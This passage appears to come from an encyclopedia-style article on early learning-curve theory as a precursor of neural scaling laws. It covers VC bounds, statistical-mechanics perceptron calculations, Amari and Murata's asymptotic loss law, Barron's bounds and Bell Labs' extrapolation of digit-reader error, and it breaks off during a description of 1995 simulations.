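# Learning curves before deep learning: early precursors of neural scaling laws

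## What a learning curve measures, and what theory guaranteed by 1990

In machine learning, a learning curve is a graph of a trained system's error against the number of examples in its training set. Its main practical use is to show whether more data would be worth the cost. Suppose a program for reading handwritten digits gets 12% of new digits wrong after training on 10,000 examples. Training on a million examples could leave the error rate nearly unchanged or cut it to a hundredth, and collecting a million labeled digits to find out is expensive. Since 2017, developers of large neural networks have predicted the effect of more data with neural scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of smaller training runs. Physicists, statisticians and engineers worked on the same problem from about 1990, with far smaller systems.

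The idea comes from psychology. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, trace it to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who reported in 1885 how many repetitions a person needs to memorize longer and longer strings of syllables. The earliest use of the term for learning machines that they found dates from 1957. A learning curve compares finished training runs on training sets of different sizes. Many engineers also use the term for a graph of the error during a single run, as the system passes over the same examples repeatedly, but Viering and Loog call that a training curve.

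### Errors, floors and exponents

A system's training error is the share of its training examples that it gets wrong, and its test error is the share it gets wrong among new examples from the same source. A system that has memorized its training set makes no mistakes on it but may still do badly on new examples. The test error also depends on which examples are in the training set. A learning curve therefore plots the expected test error, or generalization error, against n, where the expected error is the average over all possible training sets of size n. Researchers estimate it by drawing several random training sets of each size, training on each one, testing on the remaining examples and averaging the results.

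Whether the error can reach zero depends on how well the model matches the task. In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, used the example of learning which men are of "medium build" from their heights and weights. A man counts as medium build if he weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and is between 5'4" and 6'0" tall, which makes a rectangle on a plot of height against weight. An algorithm that chooses among all upright rectangles can represent this rule perfectly, so the rule is realizable. If the true region were an oval, or if the person labeling the men sometimes made mistakes, no rectangle would get every case right. The rule would then be unrealizable, and some error, called the floor of the learning curve, would remain however many examples the algorithm got.

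The floor depends on the learning method as well as the task. Take inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, where an input x has the label 1 with probability x and the label 0 otherwise. A nearest-neighbor classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training example. Viering and Loog quote an exact formula for its expected test error on this problem, due to Peterson:

error = 1/3 + (3n + 5) / (2(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3))

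The error is 1/2 with one example and about 0.344 with ten, and it never falls below 1/3. A classifier that outputs 1 for every input above 1/2 would have an error of only 1/4.

For large n, the second term in Peterson's formula is close to 1.5/n². The curve then has the form that comes up again and again in this field, the power law:

error = a + b/n^γ

Here a is the floor, b is the amplitude and γ is the exponent. The excess error, b/n^γ, is the part that more data can remove. Taking logarithms gives log(error − a) = log b − γ log n, so the excess error plotted on log-log axes is a straight line with slope −γ. The total error gives a straight line only if the floor is zero. With a = 0.02, b = 10 and γ = 1/2, for example, the total error is 12% at 10,000 examples, 3% at a million and 2.1% at 100 million. Each hundredfold increase in data divides the excess error by ten, but it divides the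 total error by four the first time and by about 1.4 the second. Someone who plotted the total error would see the line bend and might conclude that the power law had failed.

If the exponent is γ, doubling the data divides the excess error by 2^γ, so halving the excess error takes 2^(1/γ) times as much data. The last column of the table applies this to the digit reader, assuming its floor is zero.

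| Exponent γ | Data needed to halve the excess error | Error at 1,000,000 examples, if it is 12% at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 0.12% |
| 1/2 | 4 times | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 7.6% |

A single measurement cannot distinguish these cases, because a, b and γ are all unknown. Several measurements may also fail to distinguish them, because over a short range of n, a curve with a small exponent and no floor looks much like a curve with a larger exponent that is approaching its floor. The two curves lead to very different forecasts.

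Not every learning curve is a power law. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart pointed out that if two equally common classes lie far enough apart, a nearest-neighbor classifier mislabels a point only when all n training examples come from the other class. Its expected error is then 2^(−n), which falls faster than any power of n.

### The Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds

By 1990 the most general results about learning curves were upper bounds on the error. They came from work that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in the Soviet Union from 1971 on, and from a model of learning that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. These bounds hold for any distribution of inputs, as long as training and test examples come from the same source.

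The medium-build problem shows how this is possible. The algorithm chooses the smallest rectangle that contains every man labeled as medium. This rectangle lies inside the true one, so all its errors fall in the gap between them. Suppose four strips run just inside the four sides of the true rectangle, each wide enough to hold a share ε/4 of the population. If at least one training example lands in each strip, the gap lies within the strips and the error is at most ε. After n examples, a given strip is still empty with probability (1 − ε/4)^n, which is less than e^(−εn/4), so (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough to keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With 95% confidence, an error of 10% takes 176 examples and an error of 1% takes 1,753, about ten times as many. These numbers are sufficient for any distribution of heights and weights.

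To extend such guarantees beyond rectangles, Vapnik and Chervonenkis needed a measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. Their measure, now called the VC dimension and written d, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a straight line in the plane can classify points by labeling one side 1 and the other 0. Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight possible labelings, and a line can produce each one. For any four points, some labeling is impossible. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from all three. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3. For flat boundaries in a space of k dimensions, it is k + 1.

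This number matters because fitting the training set is evidence of learning only if the class could have failed to fit it. Lines can produce any labeling of three points, so a perfect fit to three examples is no evidence of learning. A hundred points have about 10^30 labelings, and lines can produce fewer than 750,000 of them, so a perfect fit to a hundred examples is hard to get by luck. A classifier with true error ε labels n random examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Once n is well above d, the number of labelings available to the class grows only like n^d. The probability shrinks faster than the number of labelings grows, so beyond a certain n it is unlikely that any bad classifier still fits the data.

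Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, summarize the resulting bounds for algorithms that make as few training errors as possible. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they are:

- d/n, for a realizable rule;
- √(d/n) above the best error achievable within the class, for an unrealizable rule.

With d = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the bounds are 0.01 and 0.1. Bringing the second down to 0.01 would take 10 million examples. The exponent drops from 1 to 1/2 because the algorithm can no longer discard a classifier for making one mistake. It has to compare error rates estimated from n examples, which fluctuate by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The size of the slowdown depends on the floor, a. Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, showed that the worst-case excess error is at least of order √(a·d/n)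 for large n, so a task with a floor near zero can behave much like a realizable one.

These worst-case bounds are close to the best possible. *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning* (Antos and Lugosi, 1998) cites earlier results showing that, for realizable rules, some algorithm achieves an expected error of at most d/n on every problem in the class, while every algorithm has an expected error of at least about d/(5.4n) on some problem. In the example above, the best algorithm's worst-case expected error is therefore between 0.0018 and 0.01.

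The simplified formula omits constants and logarithms that make a large difference. In 1989, Blumer and colleagues proved a guarantee for any algorithm that fits its training set perfectly. For d = 1,000 and an error of 1%, their guarantee requires about 8.3 million examples, while the simplified formula gives 100,000.

For neural networks, the key step was finding the VC dimension, d. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, studied networks of simple on-off units. They showed that d is at most the number of parameters times a logarithmic factor, and that with one hidden layer it is at least roughly the number of parameters. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of examples needed is the number of parameters divided by the target error, or about ten examples per parameter for 90% accuracy. The engineer Bernard Widrow had already suggested that rule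 of thumb from experience. Baum and Haussler could only prove a much weaker result. For a network with 100 units and 10,000 parameters, their theorem requires some 33 million examples, while the rule of thumb gives 100,000. They thought the constant in their bound was certainly too large.

### What the bounds leave open

d/n is an upper bound on many learning curves, rather than a single learning curve with exponent 1. The worst distribution of inputs for 1,000 examples may differ from the worst one for 10,000, whereas someone who collects more data for a real task keeps drawing from the same distribution.

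Worst-case error can fall much more slowly than the error on any fixed problem. Suppose that only two classifiers are possible and that they disagree on a share ε of inputs. Until a training example falls in that share, the algorithm can only pick one of them at random, so its expected error after n examples is ½ε(1 − ε)^n. For any fixed ε, this falls exponentially with n. But the worst ε for each n is about 1/n, which gives an error of about 1/(5.4n), so the maximum over all the curves follows a power law with exponent 1. If ε is 0.01, the expected error after 1,000 examples is more than 800 times smaller than the worst case. Antos and Lugosi make the same point about any finite class of classifiers, and the VC dimension of such a class can be arbitrarily large.

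For other classes, the upper bound on error is realistic. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of finding a threshold on a line, where for every algorithm there is some fixed distribution on which its error falls no faster than 1/n. The VC dimension alone does not determine which kind a class is.

The bounds are also uninformative when n is smaller than d, because they then guarantee only an error rate below 1, which is trivial. This was a problem for neural networks because Haussler and colleagues cite experiments with handwritten characters in which networks did well with considerably fewer examples than parameters. Even where the bounds are informative, a learning curve can take any shape below them. By the early 1990s, physicists were calculating curves with sudden drops and curves with exponents other than 1 and 1/2.

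*Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error* (Devroye, 1982) showed that no learning algorithm can guarantee a power law on every task, even if the exponent may depend on the task. As Devroye and Lugosi restate the result, for any learning algorithm and any sequence of numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a fixed distribution for which the expected error exceeds the best possible error by at least that sequence at infinitely many sample sizes n. The sequence could be 1/ln n, which falls more slowly than any power law. Halving it requires squaring the number of examples, for instance from a million to a trillion.

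One distribution this bad is spread over an endless list of unrelated inputs, each with a label that must be memorized. After n examples, the algorithm has seen at most n of these inputs and can only guess the labels of the rest. If the rare inputs together make up a large enough share of the total probability, the error can fall arbitrarily slowly.

Later work determined which guarantees are possible when the distribution stays fixed. For realizable rules, Bousquet and colleagues proved that the best guaranteed rate for a class is always one of three: exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow. In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke and Moran (2026) found four possibilities once unrealizable rules are allowed: exponential, nearly exponential, somewhat faster than 1/√n, and arbitrarily slow. Neither list includes a power law with an exponent of 0.1. If a curve keeps falling at that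 rate, either the algorithm is not the best one for its class or the class has no guaranteed rate, in which case the exponent has to be measured from data. Devroye had already concluded in 1982 that any result about the rate of convergence must rest on assumptions about the distribution. The physicists who took up learning curves around 1990 made very specific assumptions about it.

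## Theories of the typical learning curve, 1990 to 1996

The physicists calculated the average error of a system trained on one particular kind of task, rather than bounding the worst case. Their methods came from statistical mechanics, which derives the bulk properties of a material, such as its magnetization, from the random behavior of its atoms. *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited* (Biehl, 2021) traces their interest in neural networks to John Hopfield, who pointed out in 1982 that simple networks resemble models of disordered magnets. Elizabeth Gardner extended the methods to learning in the late 1980s.

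### A student, a teacher and a temperature

In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992), Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby calculated learning curves for several simple networks. In such calculations, a teacher network labels random inputs, and a student network adjusts its weights to reproduce the labels. If the student has the same design as the teacher, the teacher's rule is called realizable.

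The standard example is the perceptron, which multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. The inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The student's error then depends only on R, its overlap with the teacher, defined as the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. The two networks disagree on inputs that fall between their boundaries, so the error is arccos(R)/π. It is 1/2 when the vectors are at right angles, 1/10 when they are 18 degrees apart and 0 when they point in the same direction.

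The physicists assumed that training ends at a random weight vector, rather than analyzing a specific training algorithm. The probability of each vector is proportional to e^(−E/T), where E is the number of training errors it makes and T is a formal temperature. E corresponds to the energy of a physical system. At T = 0, training always ends with the fewest possible errors, and at higher temperatures it often ends with more.

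In this formula, each training error makes a weight vector less probable, but far more weight vectors have a poor overlap with the teacher than a good one. The vectors with overlap R form a sphere with a radius proportional to √(1 − R²), so their volume is roughly proportional to (1 − R²)^(N/2). With 100 weights, the vectors at R = 0.5 have less than a millionth of the volume of those at R = 0. The logarithm of the volume is proportional to N, while the number of errors is proportional to n. If N grows and n does not, the difference in volume outweighs the effect of the errors, and the student learns almost nothing. Seung and colleagues concluded that n should generally grow in proportion to N to achieve a given reduction in error.

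The calculation is easiest at high temperature. Each example then has little influence, so the student needs a great many: n = λNT, where the load λ stays fixed as T grows. With so many examples, the training error is almost the same as the test error, and n·arccos(R)/π can replace E. The probability of an overlap R is then proportional to e^(−Nf), where

f = λ·arccos(R)/π − ½ ln(1 − R²)

For large N, nearly all the probability lies at the value of R that minimizes f. Setting the derivative to zero gives R/√(1 − R²) = λ/π, or

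R = λ/√(λ² + π²)

The error is about 0.40 at λ = 1, 0.097 at λ = 10 and 0.010 at λ = 100. For large λ it approaches 1/λ, a power law with exponent 1 and no floor. Biehl, who reproduces this calculation, notes that more exact methods give the same exponent but a different amplitude at lower temperatures.

### Sudden learning

The curve changes completely if each weight can only be +1 or −1. The volume of weight vectors then becomes a count. If p = (1 + R)/2 is the share of weights on which student and teacher agree, the function to minimize is

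f = λ·arccos(R)/π + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At small loads, f has two minima, one at R = 1, where the student is a perfect copy of the teacher, and one at a poor overlap. The poor-overlap state has the lower f until λ reaches about 1.69. Beyond that load the perfect copy has the lower f, so the error in the most probable state jumps from about 0.30 to zero.

A real training run may make the jump late. The poor state remains a local minimum until λ is about 2.08, so an algorithm that changes a few weights at a time can get stuck in it. When the poor state becomes unstable, its error is about 0.19. Biehl cites training simulations that showed related effects.

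The jump occurs because no imperfect student has an error close to zero. With 100 weights, even a student that differs from the teacher in only one weight has an error of 6.4%. Several groups found the transition with physicists' methods, including Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990) in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*. Baum and Lyuu (1991) then proved it rigorously in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*.

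Seung and colleagues concluded that if a network's weights vary continuously and its units respond smoothly to their inputs, its learning curve eventually follows an inverse power law. Other networks may also follow one, as the perceptron with continuous weights does, or they may learn suddenly.

Much of this work relied on the annealed approximation. An exact calculation requires averaging, over all training sets, the logarithm of a sum over all possible students. Physicists had a technique for this, the replica method, but it was difficult and lacked a rigorous justification. The annealed approximation instead takes the logarithm of the average, which is much easier to calculate, but a few unusual training sets can dominate the result. The approximation becomes exact at high temperature.

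Seung and colleagues compared the shortcuts with replica calculations for perceptrons. The two agreed very well for realizable rules, but for unrealizable rules the shortcuts generally gave the wrong shape for the learning curve. This was a serious limitation, because a network can match few real tasks exactly. With unrealizable rules, a higher temperature also sometimes lowered the test error, and the best solutions could lie in many separate places with high barriers between them.

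### Exponents with and without noise

*Four Types of Learning Curves* (Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto, 1992) used the annealed approximation to classify how the error behaves for large n. It distinguished deterministic machines, which always give the same answer to the same input, from stochastic machines, which answer at random with probabilities that depend on the input.

| Labels in the training set | Machine | Error for large n |
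|---|---|---|
| No noise | Deterministic, with a single correct setting of its parameters | b/n |
| No noise | Deterministic, with a whole region of correct settings | b/n² |
| Noise | Deterministic | b/√n |
| Noise | Stochastic | a + b/n |

A short argument gives the two rates for noiseless examples. Suppose V(n) is the volume of parameter settings that fit the first n examples. A machine chosen at random from this volume gets the next example right with probability V(n + 1)/V(n). The annealed approximation averages the two volumes separately before dividing. A setting with error ε fits n examples with probability (1 − ε)^n, so most of the remaining settings have errors of about 1/n or less. If the machine has N parameters, only one setting is correct, and the error grows in proportion to the distance from it, the average volume is proportional to 1/n^N. The ratio is then (n/(n + 1))^N,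 so the expected error is about N/n.

If no inputs ever fall near the boundary between the classes, the boundary can move slightly without changing any answer, so the correct settings fill a region of fixed volume V. The settings that fit n examples consist of this region and a thin layer around it with a volume of about c/n, where c is a constant. The ratio is then about 1 − c/(Vn²), so the error is proportional to 1/n².

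*A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993) proves a related law for noise-free yes/no machines of any architecture. The average predictive entropy, which measures how unexpected the next label is, falls as N/n.

The rates for noisy labels are less certain, because noise makes a rule unrealizable, and Seung and colleagues found the annealed approximation unreliable for unrealizable rules. In *Learning Curves for Error Minimum and Maximum Likelihood Algorithms*, Kabashima and Shinomoto (1992) studied a boundary across which the labels change gradually from mostly −1 to mostly +1. They found that the excess error of an algorithm that minimizes the number of training errors falls as n^(−2/3), faster than 1/√n.

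This exponent comes from balancing the error added by a misplaced boundary against the random variation in training error. Moving the boundary a small distance δ from its best position adds about δ² to the error, because labels near the best boundary are nearly random. The moved boundary and the best one disagree on about nδ training examples, so chance changes the difference between their training error rates by about √(nδ)/n, or √(δ/n). The algorithm cannot reliably distinguish the two boundaries until δ² exceeds √(δ/n). This happens when δ is about n^(−1/3), so the excess error is about n^(−2/3).

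Kabashima and Shinomoto compared this algorithm with maximum likelihood, which chooses the probabilities that make the observed labels most likely and then derives a boundary from them. If the model contains the true probabilities, the excess error falls as 1/n. If it does not, the error generally approaches a higher limit, with deviations from that limit of order 1/√n. The method that learns faster can therefore end up with a higher error, and a short learning curve might not show this.

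### Test loss and the number of parameters

For networks that output probabilities, there is a more precise law. The log loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. Amari and Murata (1993), in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, proved that maximum likelihood training gives, for large n:

- expected test loss = H0 + N/(2n)
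- expected training loss = H0 − N/(2n)

The floor, H0, is the entropy of the target. This loss remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities, because the answers are random. The exponent is 1, and the amplitude depends only on the number of parameters, N.

The amplitude is so simple because the curvature of the loss cancels out the spread of the fitted weights. Near the true weights, the expected loss is shaped like a bowl whose curvature is the Fisher information matrix G. For large n, the fitted weights are normally distributed around the true ones with covariance G⁻¹/n, so they scatter more widely in directions where the bowl is shallower. Each direction therefore adds 1/(2n) to the expected test loss, and the total excess is half the trace of G·G⁻¹/n, which is N/(2n). The training loss is lower than H0 by the same amount because the fitted weights also match random peculiarities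 of the training set.

Amari, Murata and colleagues (1997) set out the assumptions behind the large-n law in *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation*. A network of the same design must generate the labels, the examples must be independent, and G must have full rank, which means that every small change to the weights changes the network's behavior. There must also be many more examples (n) than parameters (N). When n is close to N or below it, a network can in principle memorize its training set. They acknowledge that it is difficult to construct a general theory for the range between memorization and the large-n law.

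*Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, by Müller, Finke and colleagues, later tested the law on a network with 8 inputs, 8 hidden units (the units between input and output) and 4 outputs, which has 108 parameters. With 5,000 examples, the predicted excess loss is 108/10,000, or 0.0108. The predicted training loss is 0.0108 below the floor, so adding N/n, or 0.0216, to the training loss gives an estimate of the test loss. A network with 216 parameters that learned the same target from the same number of examples would have twice the predicted excess loss. Since the smaller network can already represent the target perfectly, extra parameters can only increase the test loss under this law.

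Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari, in *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks*, extended the law to models that cannot represent the target and to other loss functions. The floor becomes the lowest loss the model can reach, and N is replaced by an effective number of parameters, the trace of GQ⁻¹. Q is the curvature of the expected loss at the best weights, and G now measures how much the gradient of the loss varies from one example to another. For a correct model with log loss, G and Q are equal and the trace is N. The effective number can be larger than N. For example, if the noise in the target values has variance 4 but the model fixes it at 1, the effective number is 4N.

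Murata and colleagues used the result to choose the size of a network. They added the effective number of parameters, divided by n, to the training loss and picked the network with the lowest total. This rule is valid only when the smaller network is a special case of the larger one. They also showed that if training updates the weights after each example with a fixed step size, the test loss has an additional term that is proportional to the step size and that more data does not remove.

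The assumption about G later proved to be a problem for the networks the theory was meant to describe. If a network has more hidden units than the target requires, one of them can have an outgoing weight of zero. That unit's incoming weights then have no effect, so G no longer has full rank. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) explained that in such cases the fitted weights do not follow a normal distribution even for very large n, and that standard rules for choosing a model's size fail.

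### When larger networks help

In *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1993), Andrew Barron, a statistician at Yale, studied how much a larger network reduces the error when no finite network matches the target exactly. He showed that the best network with one layer of h hidden units has a squared error of at most order C²/h. The number C depends on the target's Fourier transform and is large for functions that vary rapidly.

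The same work shows the advantage of adjusting the hidden units during training. If a method adds up h fixed functions and adjusts only their coefficients, its worst-case squared error cannot fall faster than about h^(−2/k), where k is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, the error falls no faster than about h^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many functions. For networks with adjustable hidden units, halving the error bound takes twice as many units. But this comparison holds C fixed, and for some families of functions C grows quickly with the number of inputs.

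The larger network also has more parameters to estimate. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, combined the two effects. Leaving out constant factors, the bound on the expected squared error is

C²/h + (hk/n) ln n

The first term is the approximation error, which falls as the network grows. The other is the estimation error, which rises with the number of parameters, roughly hk, and falls with the number of examples. For a fixed h, more data cannot push the bound below C²/h. For a fixed n, setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives the best size:

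h = C·√(n/(k ln n))

At this size the two terms are equal, and the bound is 2C·√(k ln n/n). Ignoring the logarithm, the best network size h grows as √n and the error bound shrinks as 1/√n. For instance, going from 10,000 examples to a million makes the best h about 8 times larger and the bound about 8 times smaller. Choosing this h requires knowing C, but Barron obtained similar bounds for a method that selects the size from the data by penalizing complexity.

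These are upper bounds on the error, and they apply to the best-fitting network, which a practical training algorithm may not find. But unlike Amari and Murata's law, they imply that the amount of data determines how large a network is worth training.

### Rigorous bounds with sudden drops

Many of the physicists' calculations were not proofs. Haussler and colleagues turned the same ideas into rigorous bounds in a 1994 paper, which had a journal version in 1996. The VC bounds treat all classifiers with an error above ε as if their error were exactly ε. Haussler and colleagues instead sorted the classifiers into shells according to their true error. If a shell contains Q classifiers with error ε, the expected number that fit all n examples is Q(1 − ε)^n. Adding up these expected numbers across the shells shows how many examples are enough to eliminate all the bad classifiers with high probability.

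For example, a perceptron with 100 weights of ±1 has 2^100 possible students, and the wrong students closest to the teacher have an error of 6.4%. If every wrong student had that error, it would take about 1,050 examples to reduce the expected number that still fit the examples to less than one. But only 100 students are that close to the teacher. About 10^29 have an error of 50%, and examples eliminate those very quickly. Counting the students shell by shell shows that fewer than 150 examples are enough.

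For large N, the number of students with error ε is about e^(N·s(ε)), where s is an entropy function. Here λ is the number of examples per weight, since there is no temperature. The bound on the error is the largest ε at which s(ε) equals −λ ln(1 − ε). For the ±1 perceptron, s has a single hump. As λ grows, the curve −λ ln(1 − ε) gets steeper and the crossing point moves gradually down to an error of about 0.26. At λ = 1.448 the curve rises above the whole hump, and the bound drops to zero. In replica calculations, the jump actually occurs at 1.245, and exhaustive computer searches for up to 32 weights were consistent with that. The VC bounds require on the order of N^(3/2) examples for perfect learning, instead of a multiple of N.

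The shape of the curve can also depend on the target rule. Haussler and colleagues considered rules that answer "yes" only when every input in some subset of N yes/no inputs is "yes". If the target has no required inputs, it always answers "yes", and each random example rules out about half of the remaining inputs as possible requirements. About log₂ N examples are therefore enough to find the rule, or ten for a thousand inputs. If the target always answers "no", the bound on the error declines slowly, as a power law with a logarithmic correction.

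With noise, the method gives exponents other than 1/2 and 1. In one example, the teacher is a ±1 perceptron that labels slightly distorted copies of the inputs. The bound on the excess error falls as (ln λ/λ)², which is close to a power law with exponent 2. A cruder version of the bound, which ignores how the classifiers are distributed among the shells, has the exponent 2/3 that Kabashima and Shinomoto found. If the noise produces an error floor below about 0.02, the bound still drops suddenly, although not to zero. With more noise, the sudden drop disappears.

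Haussler and colleagues also proved that for almost any entropy function s, there is a learning problem in which the worst classifier that fits the training data has a learning curve of the corresponding shape. Their theory was mostly limited to finite classes of classifiers, and they knew of few natural infinite classes with curves other than power laws. Calculating s also requires knowing the distribution of inputs, which is rarely possible for a real task such as reading handwriting. They described the theory as "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

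## Tests and predictions on neural networks, 1992 to 1995

Engineers at AT&T Bell Laboratories measured learning curves instead of calculating them, so they did not need to know the distribution of inputs. They were building neural networks to read handwritten digits and had too many candidate designs to train each one on the full database. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, proposed training each design on small parts of the database and extrapolating its error to the full size. The group included Vladimir Vapnik, who had helped develop the VC bounds.

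### The Bell Labs method

A simpler way to save time is to train every design on 10,000 examples and keep the one with the lowest test error. This picks the right design only if the ranking stays the same as the training set grows. Cortes and colleagues sketched a case in which the best classifier at 10,000 examples is no longer the best beyond 15,000. Such crossings are common. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression, a simple linear method, with decision trees, which can represent more complicated rules. Their learning curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, and decision trees did better than logistic regression when there was more data. Researchers working on language found similar reversals in 2001.

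The Bell Labs method uses the training error as well as the test error. As n grows, the test error falls towards the floor and the training error rises towards it, as in Amari and Murata's law. Cortes and colleagues assumed that the two errors approach the floor at the same rate:

- test error = a + b/n^γ
- training error = a − b/n^γ

The sum of the two errors is then 2a, which does not depend on n, and their difference is 2b/n^γ, which gives a straight line on a log-log plot. The method has four steps:

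1. Train the classifier on training sets of several intermediate sizes, and measure both errors each time.
2. Plot the logarithms of the sum and the difference against log n.
3. Fit a horizontal line to the sum, which gives a, and a sloping line to the difference, which gives b and γ.
4. Use these values to calculate the test error at the full size of the database.

Suppose a classifier has a test error of 0.07 and a training error of 0.03 at n = 1,000, and that these become 0.06 and 0.04 at n = 2,000. The two errors sum to 0.10 at both sizes, so a = 0.05. The difference between them halves from 0.04 to 0.02 when the data double, so γ = 1, and 2b/1,000 = 0.04 gives b = 20. The predicted test error at n = 10,000 is therefore 0.05 + 20/10,000 = 0.052. Extrapolating from the two test errors alone, with an assumed floor of zero, would give 0.042, which this classifier could not reach with any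 amount of data because its floor is 0.05.

The two errors may approach the floor with different amplitudes. If the training errors in the example were 0.04 and 0.045, the sum would fall from 0.11 to 0.105, and half the sum would overstate the floor. Cortes and colleagues noted that the difference still gives a straight line, and that a suitably weighted sum is constant. In this example, counting the training error twice gives (0.07 + 2 × 0.04)/3 = 0.05 at the smaller size and (0.06 + 2 × 0.045)/3 = 0.05 at the larger one.

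### Forecasts for digit readers

Cortes and colleagues first tried the method on linear classifiers with 256 inputs, trained to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. No linear boundary can do this perfectly, so the rule was unrealizable. They used ten training sets of each size. They used the results for sizes up to 2,560 to predict the errors for sizes up to 15,360, six times as many examples, and described the prediction as excellent. The sum and difference also followed straight lines for a network with 100 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs, averaged over 20 training sets of each size.

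The most realistic test involved LeNet, a network that scans an image for small patterns and records where each one occurs in a grid called a feature map. The group had designed a version with more feature maps, and training it on the full database of 60,000 digits would take three weeks. Training on 12,000 digits had already shown that the new network would beat the old one, but not by how much. The group extrapolated from three training set sizes and predicted that the new network's test error at 60,000 digits would be less than half the old network's. The prediction was a strong reason to do the full training run, and the measured error agreed well with it.

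The fitted exponents were also consistent with theory. Cortes and colleagues cited calculations by Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, among others, as support for a symmetric approach to the floor with an exponent between 1/2 and 1. But across three tasks, they also found that the exponent was smaller when the floor was higher, which no theory had predicted. Harder tasks therefore had both a higher final error and slower progress towards it. A mistake in fitting test errors would more likely produce the opposite pattern, because overestimating the floor makes the exponent look too large.

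They suspected that the pattern arose because their classifiers had only 256 inputs, whereas the theory assumes a very large network. Results from classifiers with fewer inputs and with more inputs supported this explanation. Viering and Loog cite two later studies that also suggest a relation between the floor and the exponent, but consider the evidence preliminary.

The LeNet forecast was a single success based on three points, which gave six measurements for three unknowns. That leaves little room to check whether a power law is the right form. The forecast also assumed a symmetry that does not always hold. Amari and Murata had derived it for maximum likelihood training, but as Viering and Loog summarize their results, it fails for an algorithm that draws its weights at random from those that are plausible given the data. For large n, the expected training loss of such an algorithm is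 at the floor, while its expected test loss is N/n higher. The average of the two then overestimates the floor by N/(2n).

The method also treated each architecture separately. The additional feature maps changed LeNet's learning curve, but the method could not predict the new curve without first training the new network. It had no formula for how a, b or γ depends on the number of parameters, so researchers could use it to help choose among existing designs but not to work out how large the next one should be.

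### The floor as a limit set by the data

In October 1994, Cortes and Jackel applied for a patent on a way to measure a dataset's quality from the floor. A small network may have a high floor because it cannot represent the true rule. As networks get larger, this part of the floor disappears, and only the errors caused by wrong labels, inaccurate measurements or missing information remain. Cortes and Jackel therefore estimate the floor as the average of the training and test errors, double the capacity of the learning machine, and repeat until the estimate changes by less than about 5–10%. The patent, *Method and apparatus for determining the limit on learning machine accuracy*, was granted in 1997.

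In *Limits on Learning Machine Accuracy Imposed by Data Quality*, Cortes, Jackel and Chiang tried this on records from AT&T's long-distance network. They used 21 days of error measurements on a communication path to predict whether the path would have serious trouble in the following week. About 33% of their 16,325 examples ended in trouble, so always predicting "no trouble" would give that error rate.

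| Learning machine | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 28% training error, 32% test error |
| Network with 5 hidden units | 29% test error, the lowest of any network |
| Network with about 30 hidden units | Estimated floor levels off, at about 24% |
| Classifiers that compare inputs with stored reference points | Estimated floor levels off at 25% |

Since two different kinds of learning machine gave nearly the same error floor, Cortes and colleagues conjectured that no machine could be right much more than 75% of the time on this task, even with unlimited data. However, they had averaged measurements taken every 15 minutes over each day, so the estimated limit applies only to the daily averages. The original records might have allowed better predictions.

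Averaging the two errors is also misleading if a network is large enough to memorize its training set. A network with no training errors and a test error of 40% would have an estimated floor of 20%, regardless of the quality of the data. The patent therefore requires a training set large enough that the training error is above zero.

### Simulations of the large-n law

With real data, the lowest achievable test loss is unknown. Müller and colleagues avoided this problem in 1995 by generating data with teacher networks and training student networks of the same design on it. They described learning curves as "scaling laws" and tested what they called the "universal asymptotic scaling laws" of Amari and his coworkers. Under these laws, the expected test loss for large n is H0 + N/(2n), where H0 is the lowest achievable loss, N is the number of parameters and n is the number of training examples.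 Their networks had up to 256 parameters and their training sets up to 32,768 examples. They averaged results over 128 to 512 training sets of each size, and each curve took three to five hours on a parallel supercomputer.

If the law holds, a plot of the test loss against 1/n is a straight line with slope N/2. For the network with 108 parameters, the predicted slope is 54, and the fitted slope was 57. When training began from random weights instead of the teacher's weights, the fitted slope was 56, although the loss itself was higher because training settled in a worse solution. The agreement was less close for a network with 16 inputs, 8 hidden units and 4 outputs. It has 172 parameters, which predicts a slope of 86, but the fitted slope was 98.

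The law held for the 108-parameter network only above about 3,000 examples, or 28 per parameter. Below that, the curve had two other parts:

- **Up to about 400 examples**, the loss was also linear in 1/n, but the slope was only 24, as if the network had 48 parameters instead of 108. Müller and colleagues explained this by the fact that hidden units are interchangeable. With few examples, the student's hidden units do not specialize. With more, each one has to match a particular hidden unit of the teacher, and the network begins to use all its parameters.
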